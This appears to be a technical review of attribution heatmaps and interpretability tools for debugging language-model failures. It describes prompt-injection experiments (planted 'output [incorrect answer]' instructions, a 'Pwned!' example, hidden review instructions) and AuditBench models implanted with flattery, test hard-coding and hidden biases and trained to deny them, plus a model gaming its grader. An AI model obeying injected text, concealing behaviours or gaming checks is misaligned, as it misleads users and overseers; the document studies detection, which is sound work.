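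Most failures were excluded during the search for a right token. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of the failures were dropped because the researchers found no suitable replacement token. On EvalPlus, 43% had no identifiable first wrong token. In the remaining cases, a single token separates failure from success, which suits the method best. When an agent goes wrong through several small misjudgements, there may be no such token. A looser rule could admit more cases, since when the researchers tried other right tokens for 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same.

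### The forbidden comma

One IFEval prompt asks for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in the style of Shakespeare and without commas. Qwen3-0.6B began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. Tan and colleagues treated the comma as the wrong token and "and" as the right one. They computed the attribution scores with AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation that splits a product equally between its factors.

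If a model applies the rule, the word "commas" in the prompt should have a clearly negative score, because it should make the model less likely to write a comma. The score was clearly negative in Qwen3-4B but not in the 0.6B model. The researchers classify the smaller model's failure as underweighting a relevant token.

They also compared methods on this prompt. The plain gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". The AttnLRP result seems to contradict the diagnosis that the model underweighted "commas", unless the word's score was positive, meaning that mentioning commas made the model *more* likely to write one. The averages for the 0.6B model's IFEval failures do not rule this out, because the instruction part of the prompt did not have a negative score overall.

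The two readings suggest different repairs. If the rule had too little weight, a developer might repeat it or move it to the end of the prompt. If the word itself makes a comma more likely, it would be better to rephrase the rule without that word, for instance by asking for short clauses joined by "and". A developer could try both repairs in two runs. A developer doesn't need a heatmap to think of strengthening the rule, since a comma in the answer already shows that the rule had too little effect.

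### What the heatmaps explained

Two members of the team sorted the clean cases by whether the heatmap showed the reason for the mistake. If it didn't, they looked at an attribution graph, which traces relevance from layer to layer. For IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap was enough in most cases. It didn't show the reason in 23 of the 57 cases in the appendix. If those 57 cases are typical, heatmaps showed the reason in about 60% of the clean cases, or roughly one in eight of all failures.

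Attribution explained a smaller share of failures in mathematics than in the other tasks. In a first round of labelling, either the heatmap or the graph explained 18 of 21 IFEval cases and 12 of 19 EvalPlus cases, but only 5 of 16 MATH cases. In one MATH case, the model had correctly written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4 and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. No misleading word in the prompt could account for this, because the mistake lies in the calculation. Tan and colleagues think that explaining it would require tracing individual neurons.

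Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks, but also the least informative for a developer, who usually knows which instruction the model ignored. The opposite pattern, too much weight on an irrelevant token, can be more informative. In one coding task, the model had to list the even digits between $a$ and $b$, and one example gave the larger number first. The loop therefore had to start at the smaller number, but the model started it at $a$. The heatmap was dark over "(a" in the function's first line, which suggests the model copied the order of the arguments from there.

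The attribution graphs added detail but did not always suggest a fix. One prompt told the model to repeat the request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request but then kept copying the prompt, producing "First" instead of the bracket that should have started the answer. The heatmap showed that the brackets in the prompt counted against this choice. The graph showed the relevance of the brackets rising sharply at layer 16, before "First" overtook them in later layers. A developer can see by reading the output that the model failed to detect where the request ended, and might put the request in quotation marks.

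These categories depend on human judgement. Before the two annotators discussed their criteria, they agreed on whether a case was explained in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. They agreed on the type of failure in only 39% to 58%. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33% agreement if the options were equally common. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% on whether a case was explained and 83% on the type of failure. This shows that the annotators had learned to apply the same criteria, but their explanations could still be wrong. They also knew which token was wrong, and the study didn't include shuffled heatmaps, so we can't tell how often a meaningless heatmap would have looked convincing.

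Tan and colleagues also used the scores to compare models. On prompts that Qwen3-0.6B had failed, larger models had more negative scores, especially for the instructions, and they take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. Part of the shift is unavoidable, because relevance scores add up roughly to the target, so their total has to turn negative when the model starts to prefer the right token. Only how the total is split among the parts of the prompt is new information. The same applies to their comparison of Olmo-3-7B training checkpoints, where scores and logit differences fell together.

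### Does a flipped token mean a repaired answer?

The strongest evidence that the scores identify influential tokens comes from a masking test on 60 failures. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. With AttnLRP, this took 1.7 tokens on average and succeeded in every case. An older version of relevance propagation took 2.0 tokens, and the plain gradient took 3.7 and failed in about 3% of cases.

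The differences between methods show that the rankings contain information, but the test had no control with randomly chosen tokens. Masking two random tokens would hardly ever matter in a GAIA2 prompt of 12,000 tokens, but it might in an IFEval prompt of 54. Masking the last few words before the mistake would be another useful control, since recent words strongly affect the next one.

The researchers base their advice to rewrite the highlighted part of a prompt on this test, but the test supports a much weaker claim. It counts a case as fixed when the model's first choice is anything other than the wrong token. In the comma example, a semicolon would pass, and so would "and", even if the model wrote a comma five words later. Masking can also remove the rule the model broke instead of making the model follow it, as would happen if "commas" were the highest-scoring token. The heatmaps cover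 the answer so far as well as the prompt, so some of the masked tokens may be the model's own words, which a developer can't edit in advance.

In a fairer test, researchers would rewrite the highlighted passage, generate a complete new answer and grade it with the benchmark's own checks. They would also run the edited prompt on other inputs, since a change that fixes one case may break another. For comparison, someone would have to rewrite the same prompts without a heatmap.

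Developers would also have to find the pair of tokens before they could compute the scores. In this study, the researchers used four large language models, human checks and a trial of the replacement token to find it. They therefore already knew where the answer had gone wrong and which token would have corrected it before they computed the scores. None of the tested models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the team turned off their step-by-step thinking on three of the four benchmarks. It is unknown how well the method works on the much larger models behind most current products.

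*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a method that needs only a model's output, so it can be used on commercial models. It replaces each token with similar ones, samples many answers before and after, and tests whether their meaning changes more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. In one example, the model's answer to a legal question depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. The method in effect automates a large set of counterfactual edits. It can be expensive, since a 54-token prompt would take 5,400 runs with five replacements per token and 20 answers for each. The paper gives illustrative examples but doesn't compare the method with others.

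### Removing passages the model doesn't need

Software can also act on the scores without anyone reading them. Language models often do worse when the important text is buried in a long context, so in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used the scores to shorten prompts. They used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which the answer depends on two passages mixed in with several irrelevant ones.

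Their method, AT2, relies on the attention weights that the model computes anyway. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and some are a much better guide than others to what influenced the answer. AT2 gives passage $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_k \theta_k\, a_k(i)$$

where $a_k(i)$ is the attention from head $k$ to the passage while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_k$ is a learned weight for that head. To learn these weights, the researchers took 2,000 training examples, hid a random half or so of the tokens 32 times in each, and fitted $\theta$ to predict how the probability of the answer would change. This costs about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring a new prompt then takes less than half the time of a single run.

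To prune a prompt, the software keeps the highest-scoring passages after the model answers once, and the model then answers again. Over 4,000 questions, pruning with AT2 produced better answers than the full context. The improvement was larger than with a simple average of all attention heads or with scores from 32 ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show the gains in a chart without stating the figures. They also tested an ideal version, which gave the model only the two relevant passages.

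Among the attribution methods, the one that needs the least compute did not do as well as AT2. But the comparison leaves out methods that need no attribution, such as a search program that ranks the passages by their similarity to the question. Such a program could remove irrelevant passages before the model first answers, which would save a run. The setting was also favourable, since HotpotQA includes irrelevant passages by design and the researchers had trained this version of AT2 on the same dataset. Pruning is also unlikely to help when a false passage misled the model, because that passage will probably get a high score and stay in the prompt.

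### Flagging unsupported statements

Many products have a language model answer from retrieved documents, but the answer may contain statements that the documents do not support. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such answers, described in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*. They noticed that supported statements tend to draw their relevance from the documents, and unsupported ones more from the model's own earlier sentences.

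The detector runs AttnLRP for every token of the answer and combines the scores into links between passages, using only content words. A small language model trained to detect whether two texts agree then checks each part of the answer against the most relevant source passages. If too many parts fail this check, the detector flags the whole answer. The table compares F1 scores, in percent, on answers from four models. For the last two methods, it gives the better result where the researchers tried two versions.

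| Method | RAGTruth, Llama-7B | RAGTruth, Llama-13B | Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance links and small model | 76.6 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 89.7 |
| Relevance scores for the whole answer | 73.5 | 75.9 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Simple classifier on internal activations | 66.3 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Comparing several sampled answers | 67.6 | 58.1 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Asking a language model | 62.2 | 47.6 | 35.0 | 53.4 |

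The gain over the best earlier method ranges from half a point to nine points, but some of the larger gaps are less reliable. In the Llama-13B set, 590 answers are supported and 399 are not. The precision and recall behind the 58.1 are possible only if the F1 score measures detection of unsupported answers, but Hu and colleagues describe their detector's recall as recall for correct answers. The difference matters because a program that labelled every answer unsupported would score 57.5 on detecting unsupported answers, while one that labelled every answer supported would score 74.7 on detecting supported ones. On the more evenly balanced Llama-7B set, flagging every answer would score 68.0, about the same as comparing sampled answers.

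The experiments don't settle whether a faster method would work as well. AttnLRP needs a calculation for every generated token, which the researchers acknowledge is slow. The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to give the same small model the passages that most resemble each statement. In a further test, the detector worked best with 15 source passages per statement, and less well with a version that selected only one or two. Showing the small model enough of the context may therefore matter more than using attribution to find the exact source. On RAGTruth, the language models that judged the answers were Llama-7B and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models.

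*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows why a detector can't rely on high scores alone to flag wrong answers. The researchers had a model choose between two people and measured how far its preference moved when they neutralised one keyword in the question. The average shift was about as large when the model had answered correctly (0.50) as when it had answered wrongly (0.45).

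The difference between right and wrong answers appeared only after a keyword was removed from the question. One question described a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton, who was associated with them, instead of Rod Stewart. According to Tong and colleagues, removing the misleading keyword from such a question often moves the model towards the right answer, whereas removing the decisive keyword from a correctly answered question tends to leave the model undecided. Their detector therefore measures the keywords' effects before and after removing an influential one, and feeds both sets of measurements to a classifier.

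Tong and colleagues evaluate their keyword-removal detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.91 on questions about scientists whose facts the model had learned, and 0.95 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. On school mathematics it scored 0.75, below the 0.81 of a method based on internal activations. On the complete set of scientist questions it scored 0.79, while a detector with access to the scientists' full profiles scored 0.99. If a reliable reference text exists, checking the answer against it may work better than attribution. Using attention or gradient scores to choose which keywords to remove reduced computation with almost no loss of accuracy.

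### Tracing an answer to a harmful passage

Google's AI search summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because a joke from Reddit was among the retrieved texts. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses this incident to introduce the task of finding the passages responsible for an answer already known to be bad. Developers face a similar task, and finding the right passage largely determines the repair, since they can delete it or block its source.

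In one experiment, documents of about 11,000 words each contained five inserted copies of the instruction "When the query is [query], output [incorrect answer]". The documents were split into 100-word passages, and each method flagged exactly five as suspects. In another experiment, up to five of the 50 passages retrieved by a search were false. The table gives each method's precision (the share of flagged passages that were harmful) and computing time per case with Llama-3.1-8B.

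| Method | Injected instructions (MuSiQue) | Time | False passages (HotpotQA) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 9 s | 0.33 | 2 s |
| Ablation | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.27 | 27 s |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2 s | 0.68 | 1 s |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.75 | 146 s |
| A form of LIME | 0.72 | 411 s | 0.74 | 170 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.77 | 2 s |
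| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.80 | 135 s |

Ablation fails because the copies are redundant, like the two outdated refund rules. Scoring each passage alone avoids this problem. It gives the model only the question and passage $T_i$, and measures the probability of the bad answer $O$:

$$s_i = p(O \mid \text{question}, T_i)$$

This simple method matched TracLLM on the injected instructions with about a hundredth of the computation. TracLLM should do better when two passages cause the answer only in combination. For example, one passage might state that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!", and another might order the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. TracLLM divides the document into groups of passages, estimates a Shapley value for each group, discards the lower-scoring half and splits the rest. It repeats this until single passages remain. It can find both passages because it also tests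 groups together.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later tool from the same laboratory, is faster and more accurate than TracLLM. It uses attention weights, but averages only the few highest in each passage, because most of the others are noise. If several passages support the same answer, they share the attention and each looks less important. The tool therefore repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages and averages the results. On HotpotQA, it reached a precision of 0.95 in about 10 seconds, compared with 0.80 in over 100 seconds for TracLLM. It also beat AT2 in these experiments. To trace an answer from a closed model such as GPT-5, the investigator runs the calculation on an open model, assuming that both respond to the same passages.

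Neither comparison includes an ordinary text search. The injected instructions contain the wrong answer word for word, so searching the document for that answer would find them with very little computation. This would not work for an instruction such as "give a positive review only", which some researchers hid in their papers to influence automated reviewers, because the words of the review need not appear in the instruction. There is a clearer reason to use a tool like AttnTrace in such cases.

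### Why software may get more out of the scores

No experiment has given the same scores to people and to a program, so the reasons for the difference are partly guesswork. One possible reason is that a program reads the scores as numbers, so it isn't affected by word length or neighbouring colours, which distorted people's judgements in the experiments by Schuff and colleagues.

The tasks are also easier for attribution. AT2 and AttnTrace only have to rank a few passages out of many at the top of a list, so errors in the scores of single words matter less. The program's action also matches what the scores estimate. AT2 learns to predict the effect of removing text, and the software then removes text. Similarly, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, remove as few regions of a picture as possible to stop the model from reporting an object that isn't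 there. But a developer usually wants to know how to *rewrite* a sentence, and a score for that sentence doesn't show how.

An attribution method that is often wrong can also still be useful in a program. Pruning is worthwhile if it improves the average result over thousands of questions, even if it makes some answers worse, and engineers can use labelled examples to set a detector's threshold. But someone debugging a single failure needs the scores to be right in that case.

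Finally, the cases differ in how easily a developer could manage without the scores. A developer can read three worked examples in a minute, but nobody can read 50 retrieved passages for every question that users ask. This suggests that people, too, might benefit most from attribution when the text is long and the units are large. In the experiment with injected instructions, tracing narrowed about 112 passages to five. A developer could read these, delete the suspicious ones and rerun the model to see whether the bad answer disappears.

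## Comparison with mechanistic tools and with editing the prompt

Deleting a passage and rerunning the model exposes a fault only if the fault depends on that passage. Some faults come from training or from an intermediate step in the model's computation, and a heatmap over the prompt cannot show either. Developers can use mechanistic tools to look for such causes in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Two benchmarks from 2026 compared several of these tools with ordinary prompting or with reading the transcript, and in most comparisons the tools added little or nothing.

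### Causes that are not in the prompt

A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. A heatmap could highlight "Dallas" and "capital" but not "Texas", because the word isn't in the prompt. An attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to one another, can include it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes such a graph, which Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude Haiku 3.5. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

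The graph was only a hypothesis, because its features belong to a second network that the researchers trained to imitate Claude with more readable parts, and the imitation could be wrong. The change to "Sacramento" is better evidence because it happened in the real model. Šekrst and Geld add that each graph takes a lot of human work.

Other tools describe the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and a person or a language model then names each feature after the texts that activate it most. The name may wrongly describe something that often occurs alongside what the feature represents. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether it represents the input as a test.

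A natural-language autoencoder writes a description without being asked a particular question. It consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor $R$, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average error of this round trip:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the method on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer contained the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", and the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before the word occurred. A developer who saw "vodka"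 highlighted in a heatmap might well have blamed it. The researchers began to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English and left the response in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which a heatmap over a prompt does not cover.

These descriptions also contain false statements, including invented quotations from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld think the problem is more fundamental, because a successful round trip shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text may still be wrong about what the activation does.

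### OpenAI's latent attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied the arithmetic of input attribution to internal features instead of words. They worked at OpenAI with a sparse autoencoder of about two million features, which they call latents. For a feature with direction $d_i$, the score at prompt token $t$ is

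$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, which falls as the model's answer becomes more probable. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature dropped to its average value. Suppose that each unit of a feature lowers the loss by 0.2 and that the feature is 3 units above average. Its score is then 0.6.

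This method is gradient times input, applied to features instead of words, with an average value as the baseline instead of zero. One gradient computation estimates the effect of ablating each of the two million features, whereas actually ablating them would take a separate run for each. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between a feature's actual value and the average, the same weakness that led to Integrated Gradients.

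To focus on the fault, the researchers sampled a bad answer and an acceptable one to the same prompt and subtracted the acceptable answer's scores from the bad one's. They then averaged the differences over many prompts. This method compares whole answers, whereas Tan and colleagues had to find a single wrong token in each failure. The method can also average over prompts because the same features occur in all of them, while the words of one prompt may have no counterpart in another.

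Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two misbehaving models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had started to misbehave on other subjects too. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. They then tested the 100 highest-scoring features from each model by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the activations while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the new answers.

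Many of the features reduced the misbehaviour when suppressed, or produced it in a separate, well-behaved model when strengthened. Fewer did so when the researchers picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misbehaving and the well-behaved model. The same feature came top in both the misalignment case and the undesirable validation case. The researchers call it "provocative" because it is associated with dramatic and extreme language. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

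This is a more demanding test than masking words until one token changes, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and graded complete new answers. It shows that the feature can drive the behaviour, but establishing that suppressing the feature is a good repair would also require checking the steered model on ordinary tasks. In the first case, the researchers also knew the origin of the fault from the start, because their model had been fine-tuned on bad health advice. The method requires the model's weights and a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations, so most developers who build on a commercial model cannot use it.

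### Finding hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured whether tools help an AI agent discover what is wrong with a model. The researchers implanted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, hard-coding answers to pass software tests, or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to the behaviour, for a total of $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

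The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most conditions it had one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the implanted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
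| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prescribed opening, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the study only prompt the model in unusual ways and don't use its internals. One technique was useless when the agent had to write its own prompts, but became the best tool when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts.

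The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict from an earlier layer. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model under investigation. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, with the same weaker training, it stayed within about one point of the result for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

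Internal tools did help a lot in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone mentioned specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder helped because it showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded more often with the activation oracle, in 14 runs, and with two of the prompting tools, in 15 runs each.

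Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could surface evidence of a behaviour without making the agent more likely to identify it, which they call a tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried it. In other runs the tool distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Agents also sometimes failed to follow up relevant evidence. On the model that hard-coded test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code.

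People had similar trouble in the experiment by Im and colleagues, where a map designed to reveal the answer did not significantly improve their choices. But evidence from a single agent may soon be outdated, and a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

Natural-language autoencoders did better in a separate audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. A model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and agents given the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations could discover this without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not help. The descriptions mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. The audit covered one model, while AuditBench has 56.

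### Predicting what an edit will do

Implanted behaviours may be unusually easy to read from activations, because training on a narrow set of examples leaves traces that have nothing to do with the current prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, called CHIVE, investigates these by editing prompts:

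1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. A second language model flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single answer.
3. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge rates how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

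In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error occurred in 1 of 30. Names such as `upper` and `lower` also triggered the mistake, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. The model had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

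Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools: activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. An AI predictor read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear-cut, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Some predictors had no other information, while others could query one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the predictors' AUROC for Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5.

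| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. Neither more tool calls nor better prompts helped. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B.

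The predictors did use the mechanistic tools, and in one case this led Opus to the wrong answer. Gemma had to look up information about streamers, and it entered "xqc" although the user hadn't named a channel. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned many famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. In fact Gemma had copied a default value from the instructions for another tool in the same prompt, and the behaviour disappeared when the agent changed that default. With the transcript alone, Opus had noticed where the word came from and leaned towards the right answer.

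The tools usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge found that the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The descriptions tended to make Opus predict that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

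Karvonen and colleagues name two main limits of their study. The predictors had read-only access, because a tool that could change the prompt or the activations would in effect have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The study therefore excludes steering, the method that worked for OpenAI. It also covers only causes that a clean edit to the prompt can reveal. Developers most need internal tools where no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard the failure on easier cases as a bad sign for these harder ones, which they did not test.

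A more recent attempt to improve the descriptions had the same problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error, and asked a judge to decide the same thing from the description alone. Reading more layers and earlier tokens improved the descriptions on most of their other tests but not on this one. They suggest this may be because activations carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

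### Neither benchmark tested input attribution

None of the 12 additional tools in AuditBench scores the words of a prompt, and all three tools in Karvonen's study read activations. Neither study is therefore direct evidence that prompt heatmaps fail.

AuditBench also poses a different task, because a heatmap needs an output to explain and the hard part of AuditBench is getting the model to produce a revealing one. For example, one implanted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. If the auditing agent already had a suspiciously positive review, a heatmap might highlight the line where the user mentions Anthropic. But the agent would have to claim to work at Anthropic to get such a review, and until then it has no revealing output to run the heatmap on.

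Karvonen's study is closer to debugging, and attribution could plausibly do better or worse there than the activation tools. Attribution connects a part of the prompt to a particular output, which the activation tools did not do. In the streamer case, a method that marked "xqc" in the other tool's instructions would have pointed to the right cause, but so would searching the transcript for the word.

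On the other hand, a word's score doesn't predict what a particular replacement will do. Gemma once turned a tabloid headline about a television star who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected" into a story about secret charity. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity. A heatmap might have marked "Crew", but its score would not have distinguished "Fans" from a replacement that left the story as it was. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also rules out any guarantee that Integrated Gradients or SHAP can predict such effects. To be useful, the scores would also have to add information to the transcript, which already gives an AUROC of about 0.81 without them.

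Researchers could settle this fairly easily, because Karvonen and colleagues released their experiments and code. Gradient scores would fit the read-only rule, but ablation would break it by changing the prompt.

### Do scores narrow the search?

In Casper's trojan benchmark, all but one of the attribution methods almost always did worse than a blank map. Casper has also argued more generally that a heatmap may add nothing to testing. It shows which features of one input a model responds to, and a developer can learn the same thing by running the model on test examples and looking for features that go with certain behaviour. Casper knew of no study that compared the two approaches. The human simulation tests come fairly close to such a comparison because they include control groups who saw no scores. With text, people who saw scores rarely predicted the model's behaviour much better than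 people who did not.

He allowed one exception, a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which highlighted words helped people find passages that fooled a classifier. Those people also had a ranked list of replacement words, so the study is weaker evidence for highlighting than it appears.

The best reply to Casper is that a developer cannot test every possible edit, and scores suggest where to begin. How much this saves depends on the number of candidates. Suppose that one of $n$ passages causes a fault, and that deleting it removes the fault. Testing the passages one by one in random order takes on average

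$$\frac{n+1}{2}$$

tests. For the three worked examples in the restaurant prompt, that is 2, so a perfect heatmap would save a single test. For 50 retrieved passages it is 25.5, and scores that put the culprit among the top three would save more than 20.

A developer can also search quickly without scores by deleting half of the passages, checking whether the fault remains, and repeating with the half that contains the cause. This takes about $\log_2 n$ tests, or six for 50 passages. Halving fails if two copies of the faulty passage end up in different halves, and it is awkward if the passages depend on one another. In those cases, methods such as TracLLM should be worth the computation they require.

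A developer may also be able to find the cause by describing the behaviour to a language model. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four case studies in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested an explanation, including the case of the answers in Russian. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training predates the case studies, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make it important to get better at identifying the right one. There were only four cases, and whoever wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced the wording. Still, a developer can get a list of possible causes from a language model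 in seconds and spend the remaining effort on testing them.

The layout of a prompt can also narrow the search. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested low-compute ways to choose which tokens of a transcript to explain. It compared 13 signals computed from the model with a simple program that used only each token's place in the conversation, such as the system message or the final reply. Several of the signals were based on attention, but none was an attribution score. The program did better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 comparisons. Each dataset put the suspicious text in a fixed part of the conversation, which favoured the program, but prompts in real products often have a fixed layout too.

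### What an edit costs and what a score costs

Ablation scores themselves come from editing a prompt and rerunning the model. The software can make every possible deletion, or swap in a standard substitute, but it makes no other edits. Only someone with a hypothesis would rename `max` to `a`, and deleting the name would have broken the code. Ablation also usually measures how probable the old answer is, while a developer wants to know whether a new answer still has the fault.

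The table compares the work each method takes for a 2,000-token prompt of 40 sentences and a 200-token answer. A forward pass runs the model once over a text, and a backward pass computes the gradient.

| Method | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | a score for every token |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | a score for every token |
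| Ablation by sentence | 41 forward passes | a score for every sentence |
| Ablation by token | 2,001 forward passes | a score for every token |
| One edit, 30 answers before and 30 after | 12,000 generated tokens | the change in the failure rate |
| Natural-language autoencoder on the whole prompt | about 260,000 generated tokens | a description for every token |

The last row uses the average of 130 tokens per description that Torrielli and colleagues report. On three of their four datasets, explaining a well-chosen 5% of the tokens preserved nearly all of the success. Explaining only that share would reduce the figure here to about 13,000.

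Gradient times input needs by far the least compute, but it gives only an estimate. Researchers often check gradient-based scores with reruns anyway. For example, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) scores small edits at each token using Integrated Gradients with 16 steps, then removes edits one at a time and reruns the later layers to measure each edit's actual effect.

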